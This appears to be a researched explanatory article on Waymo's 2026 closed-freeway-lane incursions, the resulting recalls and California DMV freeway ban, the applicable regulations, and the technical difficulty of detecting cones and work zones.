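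The changes to recognition and priority correspond to the two faults Waymo described in the Bay Area. The remaining changes are mainly meant to limit the danger once a car is in a closed lane. They correspond to much of what Slade described: his Waymo accelerated past the cones and did not stop for a patrol car, and a remote worker didn't prevent the incursion. Waymo has not confirmed that it designed these changes in response to his ride.

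Three of the software changes depend on the ADS detecting at least a possible work zone, so they are not independent safeguards. If it mistakes the closed lane for an open one, it won't give the zone more weight, slow down or change how it responds to a police car there. The phrase "may be" suggests that the car slows down before the software is certain, which would help somewhat. How much it would help depends on how little evidence the software needs, which Waymo did not disclose.

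Remote assistance could be a more independent check, since a person watching the camera images might notice cones that the ADS had misjudged. But 20 seconds is very little time to receive an alert, understand the scene and respond. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels more than a third of a mile in that time.

All vehicles capable of driverless operation had the new software by June 29, after a rollout of about two weeks. Waymo claimed that the software would "improve" recognition, not that it would stop incursions. In June, Koopman had asked what had changed that should make people believe in Waymo's next quick fix. The July filing partly answers his question by listing the changes, but it has no test results or incursion rates from before or after the update to show how well they work.

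### The return to freeways

The filing and the news reports appear to give different dates for the cars' return to freeways. Waymo told NHTSA that it "began to resume freeway operations" on June 25, while Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that the return began on July 29.

Both dates are probably right, because "freeway operations" can include trips without paying passengers. Waymo may have sent out empty cars, cars carrying employees, or cars with a specialist at the wheel. It had offered driverless freeway rides to employees long before it opened them to the public in 2025, so it would be unsurprising if it started with employees again. The filing does not specify who was on board in June.

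| Dates in 2026 | Freeway driving | Who could ride |
|---|---|---|
| From about April 20 | Restricted, reportedly in Phoenix only | Waymo gave no details |
| May 19 to June 24 | Restricted in all four freeway markets | No public freeway rides |
| June 25 to July 28 | Gradually resuming | No public freeway rides; Waymo did not specify who else rode |
| From July 29 | Open to the public again in Phoenix, with the other markets to follow | Customers whom Waymo had approved from an interest list |

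The cars began to return four days before the last of them received the update. Waymo presumably sent out only those that already had it, but did not confirm this in the filing. The company had 34 days to test the software on real freeways before public rides resumed. It did not report in the filing how far the cars drove in the first week of that period or how many closures they encountered.

Public access was gradual. Engadget reported that customers had to join an interest list in the app and wait for approval. Even then, Waymo could choose a route that avoided the freeway "for reasons known ahead of time", such as heavy traffic. Engadget suggested that construction might be another of those reasons, which would fit the new handling of planned closures. These limits were sensible, but they meant fewer freeway trips, some of them routed away from known work zones. Few incidents in August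 would therefore be weak evidence that the cars had become better at recognizing cones.

Waymo told TechCrunch that it was resuming freeway rides across its whole service area, "including areas with construction", according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*. It was therefore relying on the recall remedy in the conditions that had caused the problem. Waymo also had a business reason to return, since Gizmodo found riders on social media who had switched to services such as Uber during the pause.

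Gizmodo reported that San Francisco and Los Angeles were due to follow Phoenix within days. On July 30, Barmann (2026) still wrote, in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, that freeway service would return to the Bay Area "in the coming days". Service in Miami was to resume "soon". Austin was not among the four markets in the May pause or the July plans, but by November Aguilar Prieto counted it as a fifth. Waymo thus appears to have both restored and expanded its freeway service after the recall.

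### What California required

A Waymo spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company had restricted its freeway driving "voluntarily" and had "proactively notified state and federal regulators". KSTE reported instead that regulators identified the problem before the May pause. The chronology in the filing supports Waymo on this point, because the company's own committee acted the day after the Bay Area incursions.

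The California DMV's position is less clear. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that in November, DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the May 18 incidents. He could have meant restrictions that the DMV imposed or ones that Waymo adopted itself. Waymo's repeated use of "voluntary" suggests the latter, and the DMV does not appear to have published an order or any conditions for the summer return. If there was no order and there were no conditions, Waymo alone decided when the remedy was good enough for California's freeways.

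On August 14, the California Public Utilities Commission accepted Waymo's updated passenger safety plan. Waymo had submitted the plan in connection with a larger service area and the new Ojai vehicle, both of which the DMV had approved, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). These approvals show that California was willing to let Waymo expand that summer, but they are not evidence that either agency had tested the freeway remedy.

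## What happened on the freeways in October and November 2026?

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 11 times between October 1 and November 9, 2026. The last three entries came three days after Waymo released an update meant to reduce how often its cars encountered such lanes. On November 19 Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes, though it had not yet finished a remedy. It filed a second recall the same day over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand.

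| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incursions into closed freeway lanes |
| Friday, November 6 | Waymo updates its software to reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes |
| Monday, November 9 | Three cars enter coned-off lanes on US 101 near Burlingame |
| Tuesday, November 10 (probable date) | A car tries to pass a Highway Patrol traffic break on Interstate 280 |
| Wednesday, November 11 | California's freeway ban takes effect |
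| Thursday, November 19 | Waymo files both recalls |

### The first eight incursions

Waymo's closed-lane recall filing, number 26E086, describes a period starting on October 1, nine weeks after public freeway rides resumed. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight incidents between then and November 6, or roughly one every four or five days. Waymo may have started the count on October 1 because the first incursion happened that day, or because it chose to review events from that date. If it chose the date, the count would not include any incidents from August and September.

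Wilkins does not say where the eight happened. Waymo was driving on freeways in five markets by then, so some may have happened outside California. The California DMV publicly cited only the Burlingame incursions and the Interstate 280 incident from that autumn. If most of the eight had been in California and the agency knew about them, it would have had good reason to mention them, so the omission is weak evidence that many happened elsewhere.

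The eight incidents involved both fifth- and sixth-generation systems, according to Wilkins. The June recall had covered every vehicle then capable of driverless freeway driving, all of them fifth-generation, so the newer cars had evidently gained that ability since then. It is unclear how many incidents involved each generation. But if even one sixth-generation car entered a closed lane, the older cameras and lidar can't be the whole explanation.

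Wilkins also quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the description to the DMV, but his link goes to the federal filing, so Waymo probably wrote it.

### The update of November 6

Waymo's stated aim for the November 6 update was to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted by Wilkins. This probably means Waymo wanted its cars to encounter fewer closures, for example by routing them onto other roads. If the update did only that, a car that still reached a closed lane was as likely to enter it as before.

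Three cars entered closed lanes the following Monday, but they may not have had the update yet. Waymo's June software took about two weeks to reach the whole fleet, and the company has not said how many cars had the November version by the 9th. If the three cars had it, the new measures either missed this closure or did not keep the cars away from it.

The lack of incursions over the weekend before Burlingame is not evidence that the update worked, because three days without one would have been quite ordinary at the October rate.

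### Three cars near Burlingame

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the federal filing lists three more incidents on November 9. Waymo wrote that the cars entered lanes "marked with cones as being closed for construction". A California DMV spokesperson gave the location on November 17, telling KQED that three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, the previous week.

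The number of cars, the week and the type of closure all match, so these are almost certainly the same incursions. Waymo also referred to "construction zone encounters on U.S. 101" in its response to the state's order, which was printed in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

Press accounts disagree on whether this was one episode or several. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* says the cars entered restricted zones "on separate occasions", and attributes this to the DMV. But the DMV's account in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* describes one incident at one closure, and according to the filing, all three cars entered on the same day. One episode with three cars is therefore the better description, though the cars may have arrived minutes or hours apart, which would make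 "separate occasions" loosely true.

*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries in the autumn, including three at Burlingame. Counting Burlingame once gives nine episodes. The three entries are weaker evidence of a widespread fault because a shared site could mean a local cause, as it could for the five Phoenix incursions on April 19. They do suggest that the mistake was repeatable. If the cars arrived some time apart, the entries also suggest that Waymo did not warn the later cars after the first had gone in.

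In another apparent mix-up, *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) treats a passenger's recording of a Waymo speeding through cones as footage of the three Burlingame cars. The recording is from May and shows Elliot Slade's ride. The confusion probably arose because both incidents happened on the same freeway.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 closed-lane incursions, according to Rivers. The DMV did not allege any either, but it was concerned that the cars had repeatedly entered active work zones containing workers, vehicles and equipment. Waymo has not published how close its cars came to anyone, so its report of no collisions does not distinguish between driving along an empty buffer and passing within a few feet of a road crew.

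### The traffic break on Interstate 280

A driverless Waymo came up to a line of cars on northbound Interstate 280 near John Daly Boulevard, just south of San Francisco, while California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers were holding back traffic to clear debris. The Waymo edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. A patrol car swerved into the gap, and the Waymo eventually moved back into line. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* gives the fullest account of the incident.

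The CHP told NBC Bay Area that several officers had moved their cars to block the Waymo. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police cut it off.

Other accounts describe bolder driving. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, describes the car speeding past traffic and coming dangerously close to a patrol car, and Barmann describes it "blasting past" in the fast lane. It may have approached quickly and then slowed down near the patrol cars. All four writers agree that it tried to get past them.

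Maxwell noticed that the car switched on its turn signal at one point. This suggests that the automated driving system was planning an ordinary lane change around slow vehicles and had not recognized that the patrol cars were holding traffic back. Barmann asks whether a Waymo recognizes the police at all when their lights aren't flashing. The video doesn't show whether it does, because the system could identify a patrol car correctly and still misinterpret its weaving.

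The officers on the scene had to improvise with their own cars and did not coordinate with Waymo's remote staff. The CHP said it had no contact with the company before or after the incident. Maxwell explains that since July 1, California has required driverless car companies to run an emergency line on which first responders can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds. But an officer weaving across a freeway to slow traffic would find it hard to make even a call answered that quickly.

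The date of the incident is also in dispute. Potter puts it on Friday, November 6. Maxwell, writing on November 11, put it on Tuesday, which was November 10. Maxwell's date is not conclusive by itself, since ABC7 shared the video that same Tuesday and the day of posting is easily mistaken for the day of the event. The other reports favor it, however:

- KQED, citing the DMV spokesperson, placed the incident in the week before November 17.
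- Barmann, also writing on November 17, placed it "early last week".
- Rivers placed it one day after the three-car incursion, which the filing dates to November 9.

November 10 is therefore the most likely date, though some of these writers may have relied on one another. That would put the incident four days after the freeway update, one day after Burlingame and one day before the state's order, which Kelety (2026) covered in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Potter's date would put it on the day of the update.

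### The recall for closed freeway lanes

Waymo filed both recalls on Thursday, November 19. They reached the news the next day, when the company confirmed them to Reuters, whose report appears in Claims Journal as *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). By then California's ban had been in force for eight days. *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After They Drove Into Closed Freeway Lanes* (Chen, 2026) and *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) both note that the recalls came after the ban. This order doesn't show that the ban prompted the recalls, because Waymo had been working on the closed-lane problem since at least November 6.

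Recall 26E086 covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Rivers describes this as apparently the entire self-driving fleet.

The correct figure is 4,488, which is 617 more than in June. Sixth-generation cars account for some of the increase, and any fifth-generation cars that Waymo added after May would account for the rest. The Machine Record cites a report that put the figure at 3,871, which is the number NHTSA (2026) recorded for the June recall. The report probably carried it over by mistake.

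The Machine Record reports that Waymo described the problem as "unusual circumstances" in which a car may inadvertently enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it. Waymo's cars made 11 such entries in 40 days, across two generations of hardware. That is too many to treat as a freak event, though such entries may well be rare relative to all of Waymo's freeway driving.

Waymo had no final remedy when it filed. As an interim measure, it is keeping its cars off freeways altogether, which Rivers compares with the company's flood recall earlier in the year. This prevents further incursions into closed freeway lanes while the pause lasts, so the absence of incursions can't show that the software has improved.

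In a statement to Gizmodo that Wilkins quotes, a company spokesperson called the two recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". The spokesperson said the recalls were meant to improve how the Waymo Driver handles closed freeway lanes and intersections with manual traffic control.

### The recall for manual traffic control

Manual traffic control means a person, often a police officer, directs vehicles by hand, for example when the signals at an intersection are out. Drivers have to obey that person even if a green light or an empty road would otherwise let them go.

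Rivers's article describes the defect as a failure to "stay stopped for police hand signals". This wording implies that a car could stop correctly and then start moving while the officer was still holding traffic. The mistake resembles the one behind Waymo's December 2025 school-bus recall, because in both situations the car has to keep waiting until someone else's signal changes, even if the way ahead looks clear.

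Like the closed-lane recall, this one appears to cover all 4,488 vehicles. But this time Waymo had corrected the software before it filed, according to Rivers.

Neither recall clearly covers what happened on Interstate 280. The officers there were directing traffic with moving patrol cars on a freeway, not with hand signals at an intersection. The lanes ahead of them were closed for a few minutes, but without cones. A car could obey hand signals and stay out of coned-off lanes but still try to pass a traffic break.

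## Why did California bar the cars from freeways, and how can the bar be lifted?

The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they kept entering work zones after Waymo had supposedly corrected the problem. The agency called this an imminent hazard, a finding that let it act at once. The ban has no end date, but the DMV must lift it once Waymo's data satisfy the agency. The rules don't specify how many miles or what rate of incursions would be enough.

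### What the order covers

The order took effect on November 11, 2026, and became public on November 17. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, it restricts Waymo's deployment permit, which covers its public driverless service, and its driverless testing permit. The order doesn't affect the separate permit California issues for testing with a person in the driver's seat.

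| Activity | Status after the order | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless rides and testing on California freeways | Prohibited | California DMV |
| Testing on California freeways with a specialist at the wheel | Allowed | No new restriction |
| Driverless rides on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin | Paused | Waymo |
| Driverless rides on city streets | Continuing | No new restriction |

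ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) describes the ban as temporary. The ban doesn't expire by itself, so it is temporary only in that the DMV can lift it.

### The finding of an imminent hazard

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an "imminent hazard" as an operating condition with a "substantial likelihood" that a severe injury may occur or worsen unless the DMV restricts or stops the driving before it can finish investigating the risk.

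The DMV did not need to wait for an injury, or even a collision, because the test concerns what could happen during the investigation. Waymo's reply that nobody was hurt is relevant to how likely an injury was, but it doesn't rebut the finding.

The agency based its finding on "recurring incursions" into active work zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the November incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions over the May 18 incursions. The attempt to pass a Highway Patrol traffic break also contributed to the order.

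The emphasis on recurrence makes sense under the legal definition. After May 18, Waymo could argue that it had found a fault and would correct it. By November every car in the June recall had the new software, but cars were entering closed lanes again. The DMV therefore had reason to expect more incursions during an investigation and to rely less on another assurance from Waymo. The DMV has not published an estimate of how likely a severe injury was, so outsiders can't check how it judged that part of the test.

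The DMV's dates don't match Waymo's. Kelety reports that a DMV spokesperson dated the three-car incursion on US 101 to November 5, and EconoTimes gives the DMV's date for the traffic break as November 6. Waymo's federal filing lists three incursions on November 9. One of the dates may be wrong, or there may have been two groups of three cars. If the DMV's date for Burlingame is right, those cars entered the closure a day before Waymo's November 6 update and are not evidence that the update failed. The three incursions on November 9 would be separate ones that the DMV did not mention. The case for November 10 as the date of the traffic break is also weaker than press reports alone suggested.

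### What the 2026 rules changed

California approved new driverless-car rules on April 28, 2026, nine days after the five Phoenix incursions. In the September 2024 version of Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, the old rule for driverless services was headed "Suspension or Revocation of Permit". The draft of the new rules added "incremental enforcement measures", such as requiring a smaller fleet or shorter hours, according to Mondaq's *Californian autonomous vehicles get a revised regulatory load*.

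The final version is in section 228.22 of the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. It lets the agency restrict a permit when a problem does not call for full suspension or revocation. The DMV can reduce the fleet, shorten its hours, require a test driver or support staff in the car, or limit the operational domain, including by road type, as a freeway ban does.

The DMV normally has to give 30 days' written notice before it restricts a deployment permit, but it can skip the notice if it finds an imminent hazard. It "may" act immediately against a driverless service, but it "shall" do so if testing poses the hazard. Once it had made its finding, the agency had little choice about the testing permit.

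The DMV could also have relied on an "unreasonable risk" of an accident or injury, a phrase the rules do not define, as Inside Global Tech notes. For a deployment permit, that ground requires the 30-day notice, so Waymo could have kept driving on freeways until mid-December.

Some of the new rules took effect immediately and others later, so the DMV may already have had the power to restrict Waymo's permits after May 18, but it does not appear to have used that power. Waymo itself chose to restrict its freeway driving that spring and announced its return in July. In November, the DMV took control of both decisions in California.

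The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists other new tools, two of which bear on these incidents:

- Police can issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company normally has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer saw dangerous driving and marks it for priority review.
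- Emergency officials can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

The second tool would not help much with ordinary roadworks, because the rules define an emergency as sudden and unexpected, and a planned lane closure is neither. The notices are more useful, because the DMV would otherwise depend mainly on companies' reports of events such as collisions, hard braking, system failures and stranded cars. A car that drives along a closed lane and leaves without stopping may not appear in any of those reports.

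### How the order differs from the Cruise suspension

On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing, which took all of its driverless cars off California's roads. Three weeks earlier, a human driver had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV found that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The agency has not alleged an injury or misrepresentation in Waymo's case, and it could impose a partial restriction, an option that the 2023 deployment rules did not spell out. Both companies could continue testing with a person at the wheel. Outside California, Cruise paused driverless service, while Waymo paused only its freeway driving. Cruise had not resumed driverless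 rides in California when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

### The pause outside California and Waymo's reply

Waymo also stopped offering driverless freeway rides in its other markets, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The company said it had "temporarily restricted" freeway operations there to evaluate its performance. Its statement did not include a start date for the pause.

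Waymo would have struggled to justify continuing there, since its cars run the same driving system in every market. On November 19, Waymo also named the pause as the interim measure in its closed-lane recall. It could still end the pause without California's approval, but the final remedy is not ready, and ending the pause would remove the protection Waymo described to NHTSA.

Trained specialists continue to test the cars on freeways. EconoTimes reports that Waymo lists freeway routes as paused on its help page and tells customers to check their estimated arrival times, because trips on city streets may take longer. Waymo said it was still providing more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, but did not say how many rides had used freeways.

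In its reply to the order, Waymo stressed that the US 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions and said it was working "diligently and responsibly" with state officials to resume. According to Potter, the company also called the incidents "largely isolated". That description fits poorly with the recall it filed later that week, which listed 11 incursions in 40 days.

### The arguments over the ban

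Waymo's broader defense is its crash record. Potter reports that, by the company's figures, its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injuries. Sataua (2026) contrasts that record with the DMV's finding of an imminent hazard in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

The two positions can both be right. If Waymo's cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, a ban makes travel less safe whenever a passenger switches to a car with a human driver. But the cars can have a low average crash rate over all kinds of roads and still seriously endanger road crews in freeway work zones, which are a small part of their driving. Since most trips can use city streets instead, a freeway ban addresses this danger while leaving most of the service running.

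San Francisco had already raised the danger to road crews with state regulators in 2023. A Waymo can also disrupt road clearing without a collision, as one did during the traffic break on Interstate 280, when it took Highway Patrol officers away from the debris they had stopped traffic to clear.

The autumn incursions also strengthen safety researcher Philip Koopman's June criticism of Waymo's reliance on quick fixes. They are a good reason to ask what evidence supports a remedy before the cars return, but they don't show that a longer investigation in the spring would have found the right remedy.

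### Waymo's right to a hearing

Waymo can contest the order, but the ban stays in force while it does. When the DMV immediately restricts a deployment permit, the company has five days after receiving the order to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold one within 21 days of the request. If Waymo received the order on November 11, its deadline was around November 16, the day before the public learned of the ban. If it requested a hearing on November 16, the DMV would have to hold one by December 7.

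The driverless testing permit has a longer window of 60 days, which would end about January 10, 2027. But the 60 days start from a "notice of refusal", and it isn't clear how that applies to a restriction on an existing permit.

The DMV's director, or someone the director chooses, conducts the hearing, so Waymo would be asking the agency to reconsider its own finding. No request for a hearing has become public, and the company's statements suggest it will cooperate.

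### What Waymo has to show

Under the deployment rules, Waymo can ask the DMV to lift the restriction by submitting data on how it has addressed the deficiencies. The agency "shall lift" the restriction if it is satisfied, but it has a great deal of discretion in deciding whether the evidence is sufficient.

The DMV wants evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations" in their operational domain. Even after completing the remedies for both November recalls, Waymo might still have to show that a car will stay behind a police traffic break, which neither recall clearly covers.

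Routing cars around known closures would reduce the danger, but it wouldn't be enough to meet the demand for detection and response. It wouldn't show what a car does when it reaches a closure that Waymo didn't know about.

A company that wants to add a new type of road to its permit must complete at least 25,000 test miles and submit an updated safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. The rule for lifting a restriction sets no fixed minimum. A fixed mileage might be a poor test anyway, since a company could test its cars for 25,000 miles on open freeway and learn little about how they handle closures. But without a published standard, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the DMV asked for enough.

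Testing with specialists is the obvious way to collect new evidence on California's freeways. Under the testing rules, companies must report each month on when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, and they can list construction as a cause. The report for November should be due on December 15. It may omit some of the most relevant cases, however, because the rules define a failure as a malfunction, and a car that misreads a line of cones while all its equipment is working might not qualify. The DMV can require supplemental information about a failure that Waymo does report.

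The DMV can also immediately suspend driverless cars under an open federal recall of their driving system, even without finding an imminent hazard. The closed-lane recall is open and appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet, so in principle the agency could stop the cars on city streets too, but it hasn't. Waymo also has to send the DMV a copy of each defect report on the day it files with NHTSA, so the agency should have had the list of all 11 incursions since November 19, eight days after its order.

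The DMV could also let the cars return in stages. The rule that allowed the freeway ban would also let it limit the number of cars or their hours, for instance by keeping them off freeways at night, when crews often close lanes. It took a similar approach with another company, Pony.ai, whose permit it suspended over a crash into barriers and then reinstated on the condition that the cars carry a safety driver, according to the California State Assembly.

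As of early December 2026, the DMV had not announced an end to the ban, and Waymo had not announced a date for resuming driverless freeway rides in any market.

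## How can a driverless car know that a freeway lane is closed?

A driverless car can learn about a closed lane in advance, from a map or a data feed, or recognize the closure with its own sensors when it gets there. Advance information fails when the data omits a closure or doesn't match where the crew placed the cones. Sensors can miss cones and signs, and even a system that detects every cone may not recognize that together they close a lane.

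### Maps and closure schedules

*WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) warns that onboard maps may omit both partial and complete closures. A company therefore needs another source for temporary closures, and the obvious one is the agency that runs the road.

In California, the state transportation department, Caltrans, records closures in its Lane Closure System. Its public portal combines these records with real-time data from all 12 Caltrans districts. Each record includes its creation time, the direction of traffic affected and a description of where the closure begins, such as a distance in tenths of a mile from a known point. A routing system could use this information to avoid the affected stretch of freeway. The location alone is too coarse for steering, since a tenth of a mile is 528 feet, or about five and a half seconds of driving at 65 miles per hour.

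In a 2026 memo to driverless-car manufacturers, *Caltrans Commercial Wholesale Web Portal2*, the California DMV "encouraged" them to use this portal but did not require it. The portal also lists Highway Patrol incidents and links to live traffic cameras. The debris on Interstate 280 in November might have appeared there as an incident, but an incident report would not track patrol cars weaving across the lanes.

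Crews don't always keep to the schedule, and a record's creation time shows how old the information is but doesn't confirm that the cones are on the road. Delays in passing on the data make it even less reliable. If a company downloaded a feed every five minutes, for example, a car at 65 miles per hour could travel more than five miles between updates.

### Reports from the work zone

Road agencies have traditionally kept closure data in their own formats, which makes the data harder to use for a company that operates in many states. The Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) is a common format meant to solve this. The U.S. Department of Transportation wants it to bring work-zone data into vehicles, for both automated driving systems and human drivers. In January 2021 the department awarded about $2.4 million to 13 projects in 13 states to produce WZDx feeds. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain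 in *SAGE* that a feed can describe a lane as closed or shifted to the left, for example.

Coverage of work zone data still depends on the state. *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026), from the Volpe Center, a federal research center, includes a map of deployment by state as of July 2026. Even where a state publishes a feed, a company would need to check that the feed includes short-notice work.

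Equipment at the site can make the data more current. An arrow board is a panel of lights, usually on a trailer or truck, that shows drivers which way to merge. If it has a GPS receiver and a data link, it can report its location and when a crew switches it on. Cones can carry similar electronics. According to the National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025), smart work-zone devices help show whether a site is active and exactly where it is, and combining their reports with planned closures improves accuracy. *Extending the Wisconsin Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) to Local Roads* (Schwark, Collins and colleagues) describes a project that uses such devices for local roads in Wisconsin.

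A newer standard, Connected Work Zones, builds on WZDx and is aimed particularly at automated vehicles, according to ITE's *CWZ Implementation Guide and Standard*. Adoption was at an early stage when ITE, an association of transportation professionals, surveyed road agencies in December 2025. One response described version 1.0 as implemented but not fully validated, and one estimate for adoption was 2027 (ITE, 2025). Few of the closures that Waymo's cars met in 2026 therefore probably sent data in the new format.

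A connected arrow board reports only its own position. Unless the cones also report theirs, the car still has to find the line that separates the open lanes from the closed one. Although a report is a good reason to avoid a lane, the lack of one is a poor reason to assume that the lane is open, because the crew may have no connected equipment or a battery may have died.

### Warnings from other cars

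A car that recognizes a closure could also warn the rest of its fleet through the shared map. Such a warning might have helped near Burlingame in November if the three cars arrived far enough apart. It would have to be quick, because a car one mile behind the first would reach the cones in 55 seconds at 65 miles per hour.

But such a warning depends on the first car recognizing the closure. If that car treats the closed lane as open, it won't send a warning, and its trip down the lane could even look like new evidence that the lane is drivable. A remote worker who noticed the mistake could mark the lane as closed for the other cars, if the company had a fast way to do so.

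### Detecting cones, signs and arrow boards

When no warning arrives, the car has to rely on its sensors. Its cameras have to read signs and arrow boards. The lights on an arrow board flash, so a single image may show a dark panel, and the system may need to compare several. Lidar supplies its own light, which helps it locate cones at night. Radar is less useful for finding cones because plastic reflects radio waves weakly, but it can detect the work trucks behind them.

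Distance makes this harder. *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) used a lidar with 128 beams spread over 40 degrees vertically. If the beams were evenly spaced, only one or two would hit a 36-inch traffic drum 100 meters away. A car at 65 miles per hour covers that distance in 3.4 seconds, though repeated scans would add more points as it approached. In the camera images that Liu and colleagues used, the same drum at 100 meters would be about 19 pixels tall. Waymo's newer cameras have far more pixels, so they may capture more detail.

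Xie and colleagues tested detectors on 32 kilometers of day and night driving through and around a long German motorway work zone. They scored each detector by its mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the detector finds more of the real objects and makes fewer false detections. They also trained the same designs on ordinary driving data and tested them in the work zone:

| Sensors | Trained on work-zone data (day / night) | Trained on ordinary driving (day / night) |
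|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.45 / 0.45 |
| Cameras only | 0.37 / 0.33 | 0.11 / 0.07 |
| Both | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.08 / 0.24 |

The detectors needed examples from work zones to do well, and lidar worked much better than cameras alone. After training on both kinds of real data plus simulated work zones, the detector with both sensors scored 0.83 by day and 0.88 at night, slightly better than lidar alone. Cameras seem to help once the system has enough examples.

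These scores don't show how often a detector misses a cone, because they average over cars, trucks and other objects as well as roadwork equipment. Cones are probably harder to detect than the average suggests, because by day roadwork objects returned an average of 89 lidar points each, compared with 481 for a car. The tests also covered only one site and only objects within about 54 meters ahead or to the side, a distance a car travels in less than two seconds at 65 miles per hour.

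*ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) provides much more variety, with 7,416 images from 18 US cities. Two general-purpose detectors, designed to find any object a user names, scored only 2.9 and 4.2 out of 100 at finding work-zone objects. Detectors trained on the new images scored about 30. Xie and colleagues later reached 43 on the same test by using a newer design and adding simulated images.

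Small and distant objects were still especially hard to recognize. One trained detector in the 2024 tests scored 43.8 on large objects but only 16 on small ones, and a 19-pixel drum would count as small. A text-reading program read 56 percent of words correctly on work-zone signs overall but 13 percent on small signs. When the researchers cropped the small signs and doubled their size, the program read about 35 percent correctly. That is still a poor basis for obeying a "ramp closed" sign from far away, though a car gets a better view as it approaches.

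Equipment also varies from place to place. Ghosh and colleagues trained a detector in one city and tested it in others. Even after they used an established method to adapt it to the new cities, it scored lower than a detector trained on every city, by 5.4 points for cones and 20.7 points for vertical panels, the narrow upright markers that some crews use instead of cones. Nearly all the images were taken during the day in good weather, so the results are weak evidence about night closures.

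Waymo has its own sensors and training data, and its detectors may be far better than these public ones. But difficult examples are scarce even for Waymo. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo researchers searched about 6.4 million miles of driving for rare, challenging scenes. Their automatic search selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of that, or roughly 0.03 percent of the total. Construction was one of 11 categories, while freeway driving appeared most often in scenes where another vehicle cut in. However, roadworks account for a large share of the 20,000 hard clips in *nuReasoning* (2026).

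### From single cones to a closed lane

Each cone marks only one point on the road, so to recognize a closure, the system has to determine which cones form a line, where that line runs and which side of it is closed.

The federal traffic control manual advises that the spacing in feet between cones along a taper, the diagonal line that ends a lane, should be no more than the speed limit in miles per hour. Along a straight section, the spacing can be twice that, so cones may stand up to 130 feet apart where the limit is 65 miles per hour. A car at that speed travels about 95 feet per second and crosses the gap in about 1.4 seconds. California has its own edition of the manual, which can set tighter limits, but a car would still take about a second to travel between cones 100 feet apart.

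The taper is subtle too. The manual's formula gives a length of 780 feet for closing a 12-foot lane at 65 miles per hour. With cones 65 feet apart, the taper has about 13 cones, each only one foot farther into the lane than the last, so it is hard to tell from two neighboring cones whether the line is a taper or runs parallel to the lane.

Small errors in measured position therefore matter. In the German daytime tests, the lidar-only detector misplaced objects by an average of 0.21 meters, or about eight inches, and the camera-only detector by 0.87 meters, almost three times the one-foot step between cones. Much of the camera error was probably in distance ahead rather than sideways position. Even so, a system that relied on cameras might need to see several cones before it could reliably detect that the lane was ending.

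Grouping the cones by distance alone can also go wrong. Two lines on either side of an open 12-foot lane are only 12 feet apart, while neighboring cones in the same line may be 130 feet apart. A program that joined each cone to its nearest neighbor could link the two lines across the lane and treat the road as blocked. Sahu and colleagues describe this fault in an earlier method that draws a single outline around detected objects. A system that made the opposite mistake, treating each cone as a separate obstacle with open road in between, could drive through a gap without predicting a collision, as Waymo's cars did in the Bay Area in May.

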